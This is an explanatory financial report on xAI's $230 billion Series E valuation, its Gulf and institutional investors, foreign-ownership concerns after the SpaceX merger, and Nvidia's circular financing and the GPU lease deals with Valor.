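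If investors eventually valued xAI at 10 times its revenue, which is still generous for a large company, it would need annual revenue of $23 billion to justify its $230 billion valuation. That is about seven times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. Revenue would have to grow 93% a year to reach that level in three years. At the 2025 growth rate of 22%, it would take about ten years, and investors would have earned nothing in the meantime.

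X was another reason for optimism. Buying the platform gave xAI access to its data and distribution, according to Dawn's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal*. xAI could train Grok on a constant supply of new posts and put the chatbot in front of hundreds of millions of people without paying for advertising. The distribution was probably worth more than the data, because many of Grok's 89 million monthly users might never have tried it as a separate app. But most of them were not yet paying customers, judging by the revenue.

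Some investors were also betting on Musk himself. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026), though critical of xAI, credits SpaceX with revolutionizing the space industry and notes that it still has few credible competitors. SpaceX spent heavily on rockets and satellites for years before Starlink, its satellite internet service, became very profitable. Investors who doubted Musk during those years would have missed large gains. Unlike SpaceX, however, xAI had to catch up with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which were already ahead and had plenty of money.

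Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the best-known enthusiast, told CNBC in October 2025 that he was "super excited" about investing in xAI and wished he could give it more money, according to PYMNTS's *xAI Raises $20 Billion to Accelerate AI Product Development and Infrastructure Buildout*. Huang understood the technology better than most investors, but he was also selling xAI its chips. The financial investors are better evidence of xAI's appeal because they weren't selling it chips and could have invested in one of its rivals. xAI found buyers for a third more stock than it had planned to sell.

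### Why the price was open to doubt

Bloomberg described xAI as "saddled with billions of dollars in debt", surrounded by well-funded rivals and short of revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. That last claim is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's accounts. The revenues of SpaceX's three segments add up to the group's total, so the AI segment's $3.2 billion should not include sales to the rest of SpaceX, and Tesla accounted for only $2 million. The claim may be true if X is excluded, because xAI's remaining revenue was much smaller.

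The investor Tomasz Tunguz calculated an operating margin of minus 199% for the AI segment, against plus 39% for Starlink. He also noted that the AI segment's revenue was a quarter of its capital expenditure, while large technology companies had revenue two to three times theirs. The comparison is harsh on xAI because those companies have had decades to build their sales. But Tunguz also wrote that the segment "consumes capital today with the promise of future leverage", meaning that revenue might later grow faster than costs.

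Another objection is that the $230 billion figure doesn't account for the Series E's liquidation preference, though this probably made only a small difference. If a buyer had paid $150 billion for all of xAI's stock, Series E investors would have taken back their $75.46 a share, and everyone else would have received about $42.70. Without the preference, all shareholders would have received about $45.30. The other shareholders would have lost only about 6% because the Series E was less than a tenth of the company.

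Common stock also seems to have sold for as much as preferred stock. SpaceX's prospectus lists a $600 million buyback of xAI stock in 2025 as 11.8 million common shares, or about $51 each. If SpaceX converted that share count into its own shares, as it did elsewhere in the accounts, the price was about $36.40 per original xAI share, almost the same as the Series D price. SpaceX later offered employees the Series E price for their common stock. These buyers had their own reasons to be generous, so these prices don't prove that outside investors would have paid as much.

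A more serious problem is that investors independent of Musk had rarely tested xAI's price. He controlled both sides when xAI bought X. SpaceX then bought nearly a third of the Series D, and Tesla bought Series E stock at a price others had already agreed on. IFR, a financial news service, noted that Musk's other companies had been supporting xAI financially even before the merger.

The merger also did little to test the valuation. xAI's only director approved the deal on its behalf, and SpaceX used the Series E price unchanged. Dawn warned that the merger could draw scrutiny over its valuation and Musk's conflicts of interest. The agreement required approval from xAI's shareholders, including a majority of the votes held by preferred stockholders, but Series A shares carried ten votes each. Under Nevada law, shareholders who had not consented could refuse the SpaceX stock and demand the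 fair value of their shares in cash.

SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that SpaceX had left important details about xAI out of its prospectus, including the departure of xAI co-founders after the merger, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The departures could not have affected the Series E price, which investors had agreed on months earlier, but they matter to anyone who invested in xAI for its researchers as well as its data centers.

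The best independent evidence for the $230 billion valuation is therefore the Series E. Fidelity, Baron, the Qatar Investment Authority and others paid cash at $75.46 a share, and most of them were not Musk's companies or xAI's suppliers. Their purchases show what buyers would pay for about 8% of xAI in December 2025, but not that anyone would have paid $230 billion for the whole company.

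## Who were the financial and Gulf investors?

Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state, made the largest known investment in the Series E, $3 billion, or about 15% of the round. xAI did not name Humain in its January post. It named six financial investors but did not say how much each invested.

Later reports of who owned SpaceX provide some clues about these investors, because the xAI merger converted each Series E share into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, or 0.7165 after SpaceX split its stock five for one in May 2026. The evidence is imperfect because some investors had also bought SpaceX stock directly and reported only their total holdings.

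### Valor Equity Partners

Valor, the first investor on xAI's list, is a Chicago private equity firm that manages more than $55 billion. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, has worked with Musk for nearly two decades. He was a director of Tesla from 2007 to 2021 and has been on SpaceX's board since 2010. In May 2026 he also joined the boards of two companies Musk founded, the brain implant developer Neuralink and the tunneling firm The Boring Company.

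Valor's funds held 503.4 million SpaceX shares on 1 May 2026. Bloomberg's *Gracias' Valor Stands to Pocket Billions From SpaceX IPO* (2026) called this a 4% economic stake and the second-largest disclosed position, behind Musk's. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later reported holding more than Valor, with 551.2 million shares at the end of June, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Alphabet's Investment in SpaceX Multiplies 100-Fold to $94 Billion*. Gracias controls the Valor shares but does not personally own them all, since most of the money in such funds normally belongs to clients.

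Most of Valor's shares are probably old SpaceX stock, because the firm had backed SpaceX for more than a decade. SpaceX lists 30 Valor investment vehicles in its prospectus. Only two have "AI" in their names, and they hold about 2 million shares, or 0.4% of Valor's total (calculated). Other vehicles may also have held xAI stock, so these figures don't show how much Valor put into the Series E. Valor's September 2025 investment, which Bloomberg reported, was probably part of the same purchase.

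When SpaceX bought xAI, Gracias was a SpaceX director, and his firm owned xAI stock and leased computing equipment to xAI. SpaceX does not consider him an independent director, but it planned to put him on the committee that oversees executive pay and board nominations. Most Nasdaq companies must fill that role with independent directors, but SpaceX is exempt because Musk controls most of the votes.

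These ties make Valor's investment weaker evidence of xAI's value than an investment by a firm with no other connection to Musk. They also gave Gracias an unusually close view of how Musk's companies work, and Valor's clients stood to lose money if he was wrong about xAI.

### StepStone, Fidelity and Baron

StepStone Group invests in private companies and private equity funds for clients such as pension funds. Baron Capital is the mutual fund company of Ron Baron, a longtime investor in Tesla and SpaceX. xAI named both as investors but did not say how much each had invested.

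Fidelity Management & Research Company runs the mutual funds of Fidelity, one of the largest American asset managers. Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Fidelity held 302.6 million SpaceX shares on 30 June 2026, second only to Alphabet among institutions that had reported their holdings.

Probably little of that holding came from the Series E. If Fidelity had bought the entire round except Tesla's part, it would have received about 188 million SpaceX shares (calculated), so at least 114 million of its shares came from elsewhere, such as earlier purchases or SpaceX's stock market listing in June. A more realistic Series E investment of $2 billion would account for 19 million shares, or 6% of the holding.

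Fidelity also had a minor business tie to SpaceX through another Fidelity company, which keeps SpaceX's shareholder register. The fees for that work would be trivial beside an investment of this size, so they are unlikely to have influenced it.

### Qatar and Abu Dhabi

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is a sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund. It had $524 billion in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund’s $500 Billion US Pledge* (2025). That month, it joined funding rounds for both xAI and Anthropic and committed about $1 billion to a data center venture with Blue Owl Capital, an American investment firm.

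Qatar had already put $375 million into Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Any part of that stake it still held in 2025 would have become xAI stock and then SpaceX stock. QIA could therefore have had an interest in xAI beyond the new shares it bought.

MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that focuses on AI. Its backers are Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. The Circuit's *Gulf funds build future influence in backing Elon Musk’s ventures* noted that MGX had taken part in several xAI rounds and that Mubadala was one of SpaceX's largest outside backers. Abu Dhabi was on both sides of the xAI merger, so if SpaceX overpaid for xAI, MGX gained at Mubadala's expense.

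The Circuit also named the Oman Investment Authority, another state fund, as a prominent xAI investor. The fund was not on xAI's January list, so it may have bought its shares in an earlier round.

QIA had also bought into Anthropic, so it was spreading its money across AI developers. This is sensible for a fund that expects AI to be valuable but does not know which company will win. Its investment in xAI therefore does not show that it preferred xAI to its rivals. The purchase is good evidence that QIA thought xAI could succeed, but weaker evidence that $75.46 a share was a bargain.

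### Humain

Humain is a subsidiary of Saudi Arabia's main sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), and was less than a year old when xAI announced the Series E. It disclosed its $3 billion investment on 18 February 2026, six weeks after that announcement and about two weeks after xAI's merger with SpaceX took effect. Humain (2026) wrote that it had invested before the merger and that its xAI shares had since become SpaceX shares.

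The share counts in the merger agreement support this. On 30 January, xAI had promised but not yet issued $2.65 billion of Series E stock. That is less than Humain's $3 billion, so xAI must have issued at least some of Humain's shares by then. The counts are also too low to include another $3 billion beyond the announced $20 billion, so Humain's money was part of that total.

Humain described itself as "a significant minority shareholder" in xAI, and Semafor repeated the phrase in *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). At $75.46 a share, Humain's $3 billion buys 39.8 million shares, or about 1.2% of xAI after the round (calculated). The merger reduced this to about 0.24% of the combined company, a figure that The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain took $3 billion stake in xAI* attributed to Bloomberg.

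### Kingdom Holding and the Public Investment Fund

Prince Alwaleed bin Talal controls Kingdom Holding, an investment company listed on the Saudi stock exchange. It is not a state fund, but PIF, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, owns 16.87% of it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kingdom Holding-PIF Partnership Soars to $6.83 Billion on SpaceX Stake*.

The prince and his company were among Musk's oldest Gulf investors because they had owned part of Twitter since 2011. MEED, a Middle East business magazine, put their original investment at $130 million. When Musk bought Twitter in 2022, Kingdom kept almost 35 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the takeover price, and exchanged them for a stake in the new parent company. It later invested $400 million in each of xAI's Series B and Series C rounds, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia’s Kingdom Holding Buys $400 Million Stake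 in xAI*.

It is less clear whether Kingdom bought any Series E shares. Bloomberg's source named it as an investor in September 2025, but xAI left it off the January list. Arab News' *Kingdom Holding’s SpaceX stake jumps nearly 53% to $6.8bn after IPO* reported that Kingdom owned 42.4 million SpaceX shares. Its Series B and C purchases would account for about 37 million of them (calculated). If the rest came from the Series E, Kingdom spent about $550 million on that round. It probably spent less, because its stake in X also became SpaceX stock.

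Kingdom's accounts also show how an investor may value shares that do not trade. On 31 March 2026 it valued its SpaceX stake at $4.47 billion, or about $105 a share. That was the price SpaceX had used in the merger, adjusted for the stock split, and the merger had valued xAI at its Series E price. Kingdom's valuation was therefore not an independent estimate of xAI's worth. The company could switch to a quoted market price only after the listing, according to Kingdom Holding's *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026).

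PIF itself had a much larger stake in SpaceX than either Humain or Kingdom. Gad (2026), in *PIF holds $26.3bn stake in SpaceX as of end of June*, reported that PIF owned more than 154 million shares and called this a new investment. The stake was new to PIF's quarterly filing of its American shares, but such filings generally cover only exchange-traded stock. Shares that PIF had owned for years would also have appeared there for the first time after SpaceX's June listing.

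Some of the shares in PIF's filing probably predated SpaceX's listing. PIF had ordered between $1 billion and $5 billion of stock in the listing, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Draws Billions in Orders From Middle East Funds* (2026). At the offering price of $135, $5 billion would buy only 37 million shares. Humain's Series E stock could add 28.5 million if PIF's filing included it (calculated). PIF must have bought the remaining shares, nearly 90 million, privately before the listing or on the market in the weeks after it.

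### What the Gulf states wanted

The simplest motive was profit. Gulf governments depend heavily on oil and gas and want other sources of income. Business Recorder's *Saudi’s Humain invested $3 billion in xAI’s Series E funding round* (2026) gave this aim and growing demand for computing power as reasons for Saudi Arabia's interest in AI.

Saudi Arabia also wanted its own data centers. In November 2025, Humain and xAI agreed to develop more than 500 megawatts of data center capacity together, roughly the output of a mid-sized gas power plant, and to deploy Grok in the kingdom. When Humain disclosed its investment in February 2026, it linked the investment to this partnership but did not give a cost or an opening date for the data centers.

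The partnership could give xAI a large customer for Grok and computing capacity that it would not have to finance alone. Humain could gain an experienced partner and a likely user for its data centers. Because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, working with an American developer might also help Humain obtain them.

Humain therefore fits the definition of a strategic investor, and it used the word "strategic" itself, but in January xAI put only Nvidia and Cisco in that category. xAI did not disclose in its post that a further $3 billion had come from a company with which it was planning to build data centers.

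Competition among the Gulf states partly motivated their investments. The Circuit wrote that Humain was trying to catch up with its neighbors, and MGX and QIA had both become prominent AI investors before Humain's purchase. Qatar also had a diplomatic reason, since its fund, QIA, had pledged to invest $500 billion in the United States. That is nearly as much as the fund owned in September 2025, so QIA needed American companies that could absorb very large investments.

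The Circuit suggested that giving Musk so much long-term capital might bring Gulf investors more influence over time. This is plausible because Musk's companies need a great deal of money and few investors can invest several billion dollars. The Gulf funds also kept buying. In June 2026, the Kuwait Investment Authority placed an order for SpaceX's listing in the same range as PIF's, and Bloomberg expected QIA to make a significant commitment.

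### Concerns about foreign ownership

American politicians had worried about Gulf money in X since Musk bought it. In October 2022, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, asked the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) to review the Twitter takeover. CFIUS, a group of federal agencies, examines foreign investments for national security risks. Murphy calculated that Saudi and Qatari investors together owned about 5% of the company, according to Foreign Investment Watch's *Senator wants Twitter probe by CFIUS*.

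Axios suggested in *Elon Musk and Twitter's Saudi situation* (2022) that the request could matter to any American technology company that accepted Saudi money. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, also called for a review because of Twitter's importance to political debate in the United States. A social network holds data on who its users are, whom they talk to and what they write in private messages. A government could use that information to identify its critics, and it might also want to influence which posts people see.

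The xAI merger added a military concern because it made xAI's investors shareholders in SpaceX, a major defense contractor. About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue came from federal agencies, and some of its contracts require security clearances. To keep those clearances, SpaceX must take measures agreed with the Pentagon to limit foreign ownership, control and influence.

Three days after the merger, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns about Chinese, rather than Gulf, investors in SpaceX (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). Citing ProPublica's reporting, they wrote that Chinese investors had secretly bought SpaceX shares, in some cases through the Caribbean, and might gain access to details of its contracts or suppliers.

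The senators' letter is weak evidence against the Gulf funds. xAI named QIA and MGX in its announcement, and Humain disclosed its own stake. The governments behind them are American security partners, whereas the senators described China as an adversary. But the question about access to private information applies to any foreign state that invests in SpaceX.

CFIUS can start a review on its own initiative and, if it finds a problem, attach conditions to a deal or recommend that the president order an investor to sell. In some industries it can also review investments that do not give the investor control, for example if they come with a board seat or access to sensitive technical information. SpaceX's prospectus describes CFIUS's powers in general terms, in a passage that does not identify any transaction under review.

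### How much power did the stakes carry?

Defenders of such investments usually say that the stakes are small and carry few votes, and the filings largely support this. At xAI, where Series A shares carried ten votes each, Humain's 1.2% stake had at most about 0.4% of the votes (calculated).

The merger diluted the Gulf investors further. Series E holders received SpaceX's Class A shares, which have one vote each. Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each.

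| Shareholder | SpaceX shares | Share of all stock (calculated) | Share of votes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 6,069 million | 46% | 82% |
| Valor's funds | 503 million | 3.8% | 0.78% |
| Fidelity | 303 million | 2.3% | 0.47% |
| Public Investment Fund | 154 million | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| Kingdom Holding | 42 million | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| Humain | 28.5 million (calculated) | 0.2% | 0.04% |

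The percentages are based on the number of shares SpaceX expected to have after its listing. Musk's figures exclude his stock options but include restricted shares he has yet to earn. Humain's figures are based on the assumption that it kept all its stock, and PIF's figures may include Humain's shares.

A Gulf fund cannot gain much voting power by buying more SpaceX shares. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them, and SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. A tenth of all SpaceX stock, held as Class A shares, would carry only about 2% of the votes (calculated).

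Class B shareholders also elect five of the eight directors by themselves. All shareholders vote on the other three, but Musk has enough votes to choose those too. None of the directors named in the prospectus works for a Gulf investor.

Other rules restrict small shareholders even more. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, a shareholder or group needs at least 3% of the voting shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. PIF has less than half that. Valor has enough to qualify alone, but no proposal could pass if Musk voted against it.

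Valor also shows that votes don't fully measure influence. It has less than 1% of them, yet its founder, Gracias, sits on the board because Musk's votes put him in one of the five seats that Class B shareholders fill. A Gulf fund that Musk wanted to please could gain influence in the same way, with or without a director.

The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large shareholders, objected to this concentration of power shortly before the listing (CII, 2026). In a letter to SpaceX, it criticized both the ten-vote shares and the separate right of Class B holders to elect most of the board. CII was defending ordinary shareholders, but its objection also matters for foreign influence, because the rules that prevent a Gulf fund from outvoting Musk also prevent American shareholders from stopping him if he favors a foreign investor.

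SpaceX has a strong reason to be careful, since it could lose existing government contracts if it lost its security clearances. That incentive protects its classified work better than it protects X, which does not need a clearance to run a social network. Large investors in private companies also often negotiate access to nonpublic information, so a stake too small to influence a vote can still be useful to a foreign government.

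## Why did Nvidia and Cisco fund their own customer?

Nvidia and Cisco both sell equipment for AI data centers, so investing in xAI could bring them orders as well as a share of its profits. Nvidia had far more at stake because it supplied xAI's GPUs, bought xAI stock and put money into a fund that buys GPUs and rents them to xAI. The press had reported that Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion, but Nvidia's later filings point to a much larger holding.

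### What the two companies sell

Nvidia designs the GPUs on which xAI trains and runs Grok. According to TechSpot, xAI has committed to using only Nvidia hardware in its AI data centers. Nvidia could therefore expect to receive any extra money xAI spent on AI chips. The orders have continued since xAI's merger with SpaceX. *SpaceX Just Passed Intel as Nvidia's Largest Holding* (Beren, 2026) reported that SpaceX expects deliveries of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, to begin in the first half of 2027.

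Cisco makes the switches and optical parts that carry data between computers. When one model trains on many thousands of GPUs, the chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow network leaves expensive chips idle. Nvidia also sells networking equipment, so the two investors are competitors. The "only Nvidia" commitment presumably covers only processors, because xAI credited both companies with helping it expand its "compute infrastructure".

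xAI did not disclose how much Cisco invested. For a company of Cisco's size, the sum was probably minor: Cisco (2026) reported revenue of $63.3 billion for its 2026 fiscal year, so even a $500 million investment would have been less than 1% of a year's sales.

xAI's orders may have mattered more to Cisco than the shares. According to Webull's *Cisco Says AI Boom Is Forcing Companies to Upgrade Networks*, Cisco took $9.3 billion of AI infrastructure orders that year from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. Orders from smaller AI clouds, governments and other businesses came to just over $1 billion. A developer building data centers as large as xAI's would be a valuable customer in that smaller market.

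### How much did Nvidia invest?

Nvidia owned about 122.8 million SpaceX shares on 30 June 2026, worth nearly $21 billion. The figure was the first value Nvidia had put on the position since investing in xAI, according to Doan (2026) in *Nvidia has $21 billion SpaceX stake, $30 billion in Intel shares*.

Nvidia's SpaceX holding is too large to have come from a $2 billion purchase of Series E stock. Tesla paid $2 billion at the Series E price and received 19.0 million SpaceX shares, while Nvidia had more than six times as many.

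TechSpot gives a different figure, reporting that Nvidia put $10 billion into xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026. The figure did not come from Nvidia's filing of its American shares, since such filings list what an investor owns but not what it paid. If the figure is right, Nvidia supplied half of the Series E and was by far its largest investor, ahead of Humain, which invested $3 billion.

The date, at least, needs correcting, because xAI issued only about $5.9 billion of Series E stock between 1 January and the merger on 2 February. If Nvidia did buy $10 billion of the stock, it must have bought at least $4 billion of that in December.

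Nvidia's accounts provide a check on the amount. In the quarter when SpaceX listed, Nvidia moved $12.3 billion of investments out of its private-company category, mainly because the shares had begun to trade publicly. It did not name the companies, but of the eight stocks on its June list, SpaceX is the only newly listed one large enough to account for most of the $12.3 billion.

Nvidia values private stakes at cost and adjusts them when it sees a new price for similar shares. The most obvious price for SpaceX was its xAI merger price, about $105 a share after adjusting for the stock split. At that price, $12.3 billion equals about 117 million shares, or 95% of what Nvidia held at the end of June (calculated). Nvidia therefore probably owned nearly all of its SpaceX shares before the listing, and most of them probably began as xAI stock.

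| If Nvidia's Series E purchase was | SpaceX shares received (calculated) | Left to explain, out of about 117 million |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 19 million | 98 million |
| $10 billion | 95 million | 22 million |

Nvidia may have bought the remaining shares in xAI's earlier rounds, when they were cheaper. If it spent only $2 billion on the Series E, it would have needed about 137 million older xAI shares, equal to half of the Series C. If it spent $10 billion, it would have needed about 31 million. The $10 billion figure fits the filings better, although Nvidia may also have bought SpaceX stock privately before the listing.

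The $2 billion may have been an investment separate from the Series E. Doan's article connects it with the chip-buying vehicle that Bloomberg had described in October 2025. Nvidia did invest in such a vehicle, managed by Valor. Bloomberg Law mentioned the planned $2 billion again when xAI announced the Series E, so readers could easily mistake it for a purchase of Series E shares.

Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to 26 April 2026 are consistent with this. Nvidia had $1.0 billion invested in unnamed "infrastructure funds" and could lose at most $2.3 billion on them, including money promised but not yet paid. If Valor's fund was among them, Nvidia's stake in it was then worth no more than $1.0 billion, and the total commitment could have been close to the reported $2 billion.

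### What Nvidia has gained so far

Nvidia's June holding would have been worth $12.9 billion at the merger price, but its market value was about $8 billion higher. This paper gain excludes any profit on xAI shares that Nvidia bought in earlier rounds.

Some of it has since disappeared. At the end of September, Nvidia held 130.5 million shares, 6% more than in June, but Beren valued them at $19.68 billion. The shares it already held in June had lost about $2.5 billion in value (calculated). Nvidia did not explain how it had acquired the additional 7.7 million.

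Nvidia's large investment gains earlier in the year had little to do with xAI. Nvidia reported $15.9 billion of gains on stocks in the quarter to April, before SpaceX listed, and $13.4 billion of that came from publicly traded companies. Its private holdings rose by only $2.6 billion, and those included stakes in several other AI companies.

### How circular financing works

Circular financing means that a supplier funds a customer, which uses the money to buy the supplier's products. If the supplier provides the money by buying new shares in the customer, it records the customer's payments as revenue and keeps the shares.

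If a chipmaker buys $100 million of stock in a startup, and the startup spends all the money on chips that cost $30 million to make, the chipmaker reports $100 million of sales and $70 million of gross profit. That is a 70% gross margin, close to the 71% that Nvidia (2026) reported for its 2026 fiscal year. The $100 million comes back to the chipmaker, so its cash falls only by the $30 million it spent making the chips. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $30 million for shares priced at $100 million.

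Whether this was a good deal depends on what the startup does next.

| What happens to the startup | Chip sales, year 1 | Chip sales, year 2 | Change in value of the shares | Chipmaker's overall result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would have bought the same chips a year later anyway | $100 million | $0 | $0 | $70 million gain |
| It finds paying customers and expands | $100 million | $200 million | $50 million gain | $260 million gain |
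| Its product fails | $100 million | $0 | $100 million loss | $30 million loss |

In the first case, the investment only brings demand forward. Without it, the startup would have bought its chips in the second year with money from its own customers, so the chipmaker would have sold $100 million of chips over the two years either way. The early sale can still mislead investors who take the first year's growth as a trend.

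If the startup fails, the chipmaker's investment will have hidden weak demand. Outside customers did not spend enough on the startup's product to cover the cost of the chips, yet the chipmaker's first-year sales look the same as if the startup had succeeded. The chipmaker records its loss on the investment later and separately from revenue. Nvidia, for example, reports changes in the value of its investments under "other income", so investors who look only at sales would miss the loss.

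Real deals are harder to classify because money is interchangeable. xAI raised cash from many investors and spent it on salaries, buildings and power as well as chips. Nobody can trace which of Nvidia's dollars returned to Nvidia, so the better test is how many chips xAI could have bought without Nvidia's investment.

### How large could the loop be?

SpaceX's AI segment had capital expenditure of roughly $13 billion in 2025, about four times its revenue. Some of that went to buildings and power equipment, so Nvidia received only part of it.

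| | Nvidia invests $2 billion | Nvidia invests $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the announced $20 billion | 10% | 50% |
| Compared with the AI segment's 2025 capital expenditure | about 15% | about 77% |
| Compared with Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026 | 0.9% | 4.6% |

With a $2 billion investment, the money Nvidia invested and got back through chip sales would have been a modest part of xAI's spending. xAI would still have raised $18 billion from other investors, more than its original $15 billion target, and could have bought most of the same chips. With a $10 billion investment, Nvidia would have been paying for a large part of its customer's expansion, and without that money the round would have fallen $5 billion short of the target.

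The larger figure would also make the Series E weaker evidence of what xAI was worth, because half the money would have come from xAI's chip supplier rather than from purely financial investors.

xAI was too small a customer to explain Nvidia's own growth. Nvidia's revenue was $215.9 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended on 25 January. Even if the whole $13 billion had gone to Nvidia, along with another $5.4 billion for equipment that xAI rented, the total would have been less than 9% of that (calculated).

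But Nvidia has many such customers. It spent $17.5 billion on stakes in private companies in fiscal 2026, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). That was about 8% of its revenue. In the following six months it added a net $31.0 billion, or 17% of revenue (calculated). Not all of this went to customers, but Nvidia's investments grew much faster than its sales.

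### The chip leases with Valor

xAI did not pay up front for all of its GPUs. It rents some of them from vehicles that Valor Equity Partners manages, in deals separate from the Series E. Apollo, an American investment firm, described one of them on 7 January 2026, the day after xAI announced its $20 billion.

The buyer was Valor Compute Infrastructure (VCI), a Valor fund that was acquiring $5.4 billion of equipment, including Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, and leasing it to an xAI subsidiary. Funds managed by Apollo led a $3.5 billion financing for the purchase, according to Apollo's *GPU Lease Financing to Support xAI's Second Data Center* (2026). This left $1.9 billion for VCI's investors to supply.

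Nvidia was one of those investors, though Apollo did not disclose how much it invested. Apollo called it an "anchor Limited Partner", meaning an important backer that puts money into a fund but does not manage it. Nvidia could therefore earn money from the same chips when it sold them, when xAI paid rent to VCI, and when VCI eventually sold them or leased them to someone else.

Apollo and Valor arranged another purchase of the same size in February 2026. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* sets out the terms:

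- A newly created company buys the GPUs from the equipment manufacturer and owns them.
- Apollo led $3.5 billion of lending to that company at a fixed 7.375%, due in February 2031. The lenders have the first claim on the company's assets.
- Valor led the investment of the other $1.9 billion.
- SpaceX leases the GPUs for five years and guarantees the lease.

The leases are "triple net", meaning the tenant pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance as well as rent. The hardware maker receives the full price at the start, while xAI spreads its payments over several years. Nvidia can therefore book a sale long before xAI has paid for the chips, without lending xAI the money itself.

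SpaceX's prospectus lists three leases with Valor and the total xAI's subsidiary must pay under each. Apollo's two deals are probably the first two, since their dates match the order of the list.

| Valor lease | Total payments | Equipment price |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the one signed in October 2025 | $6,986 million | $5.4 billion |
| Probably the February 2026 deal | $6,633 million | $5.4 billion |
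| Third lease | $6,587 million | – |
| **Total** | **$20,206 million (calculated)** | |

xAI thus agreed to pay Valor's vehicles slightly more than it raised in the Series E. It had paid $885 million in 2025 and another $1,917 million by the end of April 2026, which left about $17.4 billion (calculated). SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees all three leases, so Valor could demand payment from SpaceX if xAI's subsidiary stopped paying.

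The payments on the October lease exceed the price of the equipment by 29%, and those on the February lease by 23%. If xAI paid in equal monthly installments over five years, the annual interest rates would be roughly 10.6% and 8.4% (calculated). xAI seems to have paid more at the start, so the true rates are probably higher. One would expect the rate to fall after the merger, because SpaceX was a safer borrower than xAI.

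VCI's investors take more risk than its lenders. If the February vehicle repaid its $3.5 billion loan only at the end, interest would come to about $1.3 billion, leaving about $1.8 billion of rent for investors who had put in $1.9 billion. If it repaid it steadily, they would receive about $2.4 billion (calculated, before fees). Much of their profit could therefore depend on what five-year-old GPUs are worth in 2031. Nvidia affects that value, since each new generation of its chips makes the older ones worth less.

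Apollo described its part as "downside-protected", which is fair because its lenders hold the chips as security and SpaceX guarantees the rent. They could therefore lend without believing in Grok, as long as they trusted SpaceX to pay its bills.

### Why the leases count as debt

SpaceX records the arrangement as a failed sale-leaseback. In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment and rents it back. It receives cash immediately and pays rent later, much as if it had borrowed the money, so accountants check whether it really sold the equipment.

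Under American accounting rules, a tenant can count as the seller of equipment if it already controlled that equipment before the lease began. This could explain why the deal is called a sale by xAI, even though the vehicle bought the GPUs from their manufacturer. A company might meet that test if it had ordered the chips and then arranged for a fund to take over the purchase.

The sale "fails" if the buyer does not take control of the equipment. This can happen when the company leasing the equipment has the right to buy it back at a fixed price, or when the lease uses up most of the equipment's value. Valor's leases look like the second kind, because xAI pays more than the full price of the GPUs over a period that probably covers much of their useful life.

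After a failed sale, the tenant keeps the equipment in its accounts as an asset and records the financing as debt. Each payment counts partly as interest and partly as repayment. So the GPUs appear on SpaceX's balance sheet even though Valor's vehicles legally own them.

The resulting debt was about $4.5 billion at the end of 2025, close to the $5.4 billion price of the first batch of equipment minus the $885 million xAI had already paid Valor. By the end of March 2026 the debt had doubled to $9.0 billion, which suggests that SpaceX had added the February lease but not yet the third lease.

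This treatment makes SpaceX's debt look larger than an ordinary rental would, and shows more accurately what the company owes. But it also makes the AI segment's 2025 loss before depreciation, $1.2 billion, look smaller, because payments on a failed sale-leaseback count as interest and loan repayments, whereas rent on an ordinary lease would have added to that loss.

### Is circular financing a problem?

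Critics worry that these deals exaggerate demand for AI. In January 2026, less than three weeks after xAI announced the Series E, Nvidia bought another $2 billion of stock in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's GPUs. Bloomberg Law wrote in *Nvidia Invests $2 Billion More in CoreWeave, Offers New Chip* (2026) that circular deals had raised the valuations of AI companies and fueled fears of a bubble.

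In November 2026, the Bank of England warned more broadly that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which made stress in one area more likely to spread, according to Reuters. The Valor leases fit that description because Nvidia supplies the GPUs and invests in the fund that buys them, Apollo's clients lend to the fund, and SpaceX guarantees the rent. If SpaceX got into financial trouble, the others could all lose money at once.

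TechSpot made a similar point about Nvidia. If spending on AI slows, Nvidia will sell fewer chips, and its shares in the companies that buy them will lose value at the same time. Some signs of strain have already appeared. Beren reported that Nvidia wrote down its private investments by $1.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, compared with $150 million in the previous six months. The write-down excluded Nvidia's stake in SpaceX because SpaceX was already public.

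Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, has acknowledged the "circular" label but said the company "sees it differently". She described the investments as stakes in once-in-a-generation companies, with limited downside. "Limited downside" is a reasonable description of the SpaceX shares. If they had become worthless at the end of September, Nvidia would have lost about $20 billion, or a sixth of the $118 billion profit it made in the six months to July (calculated).

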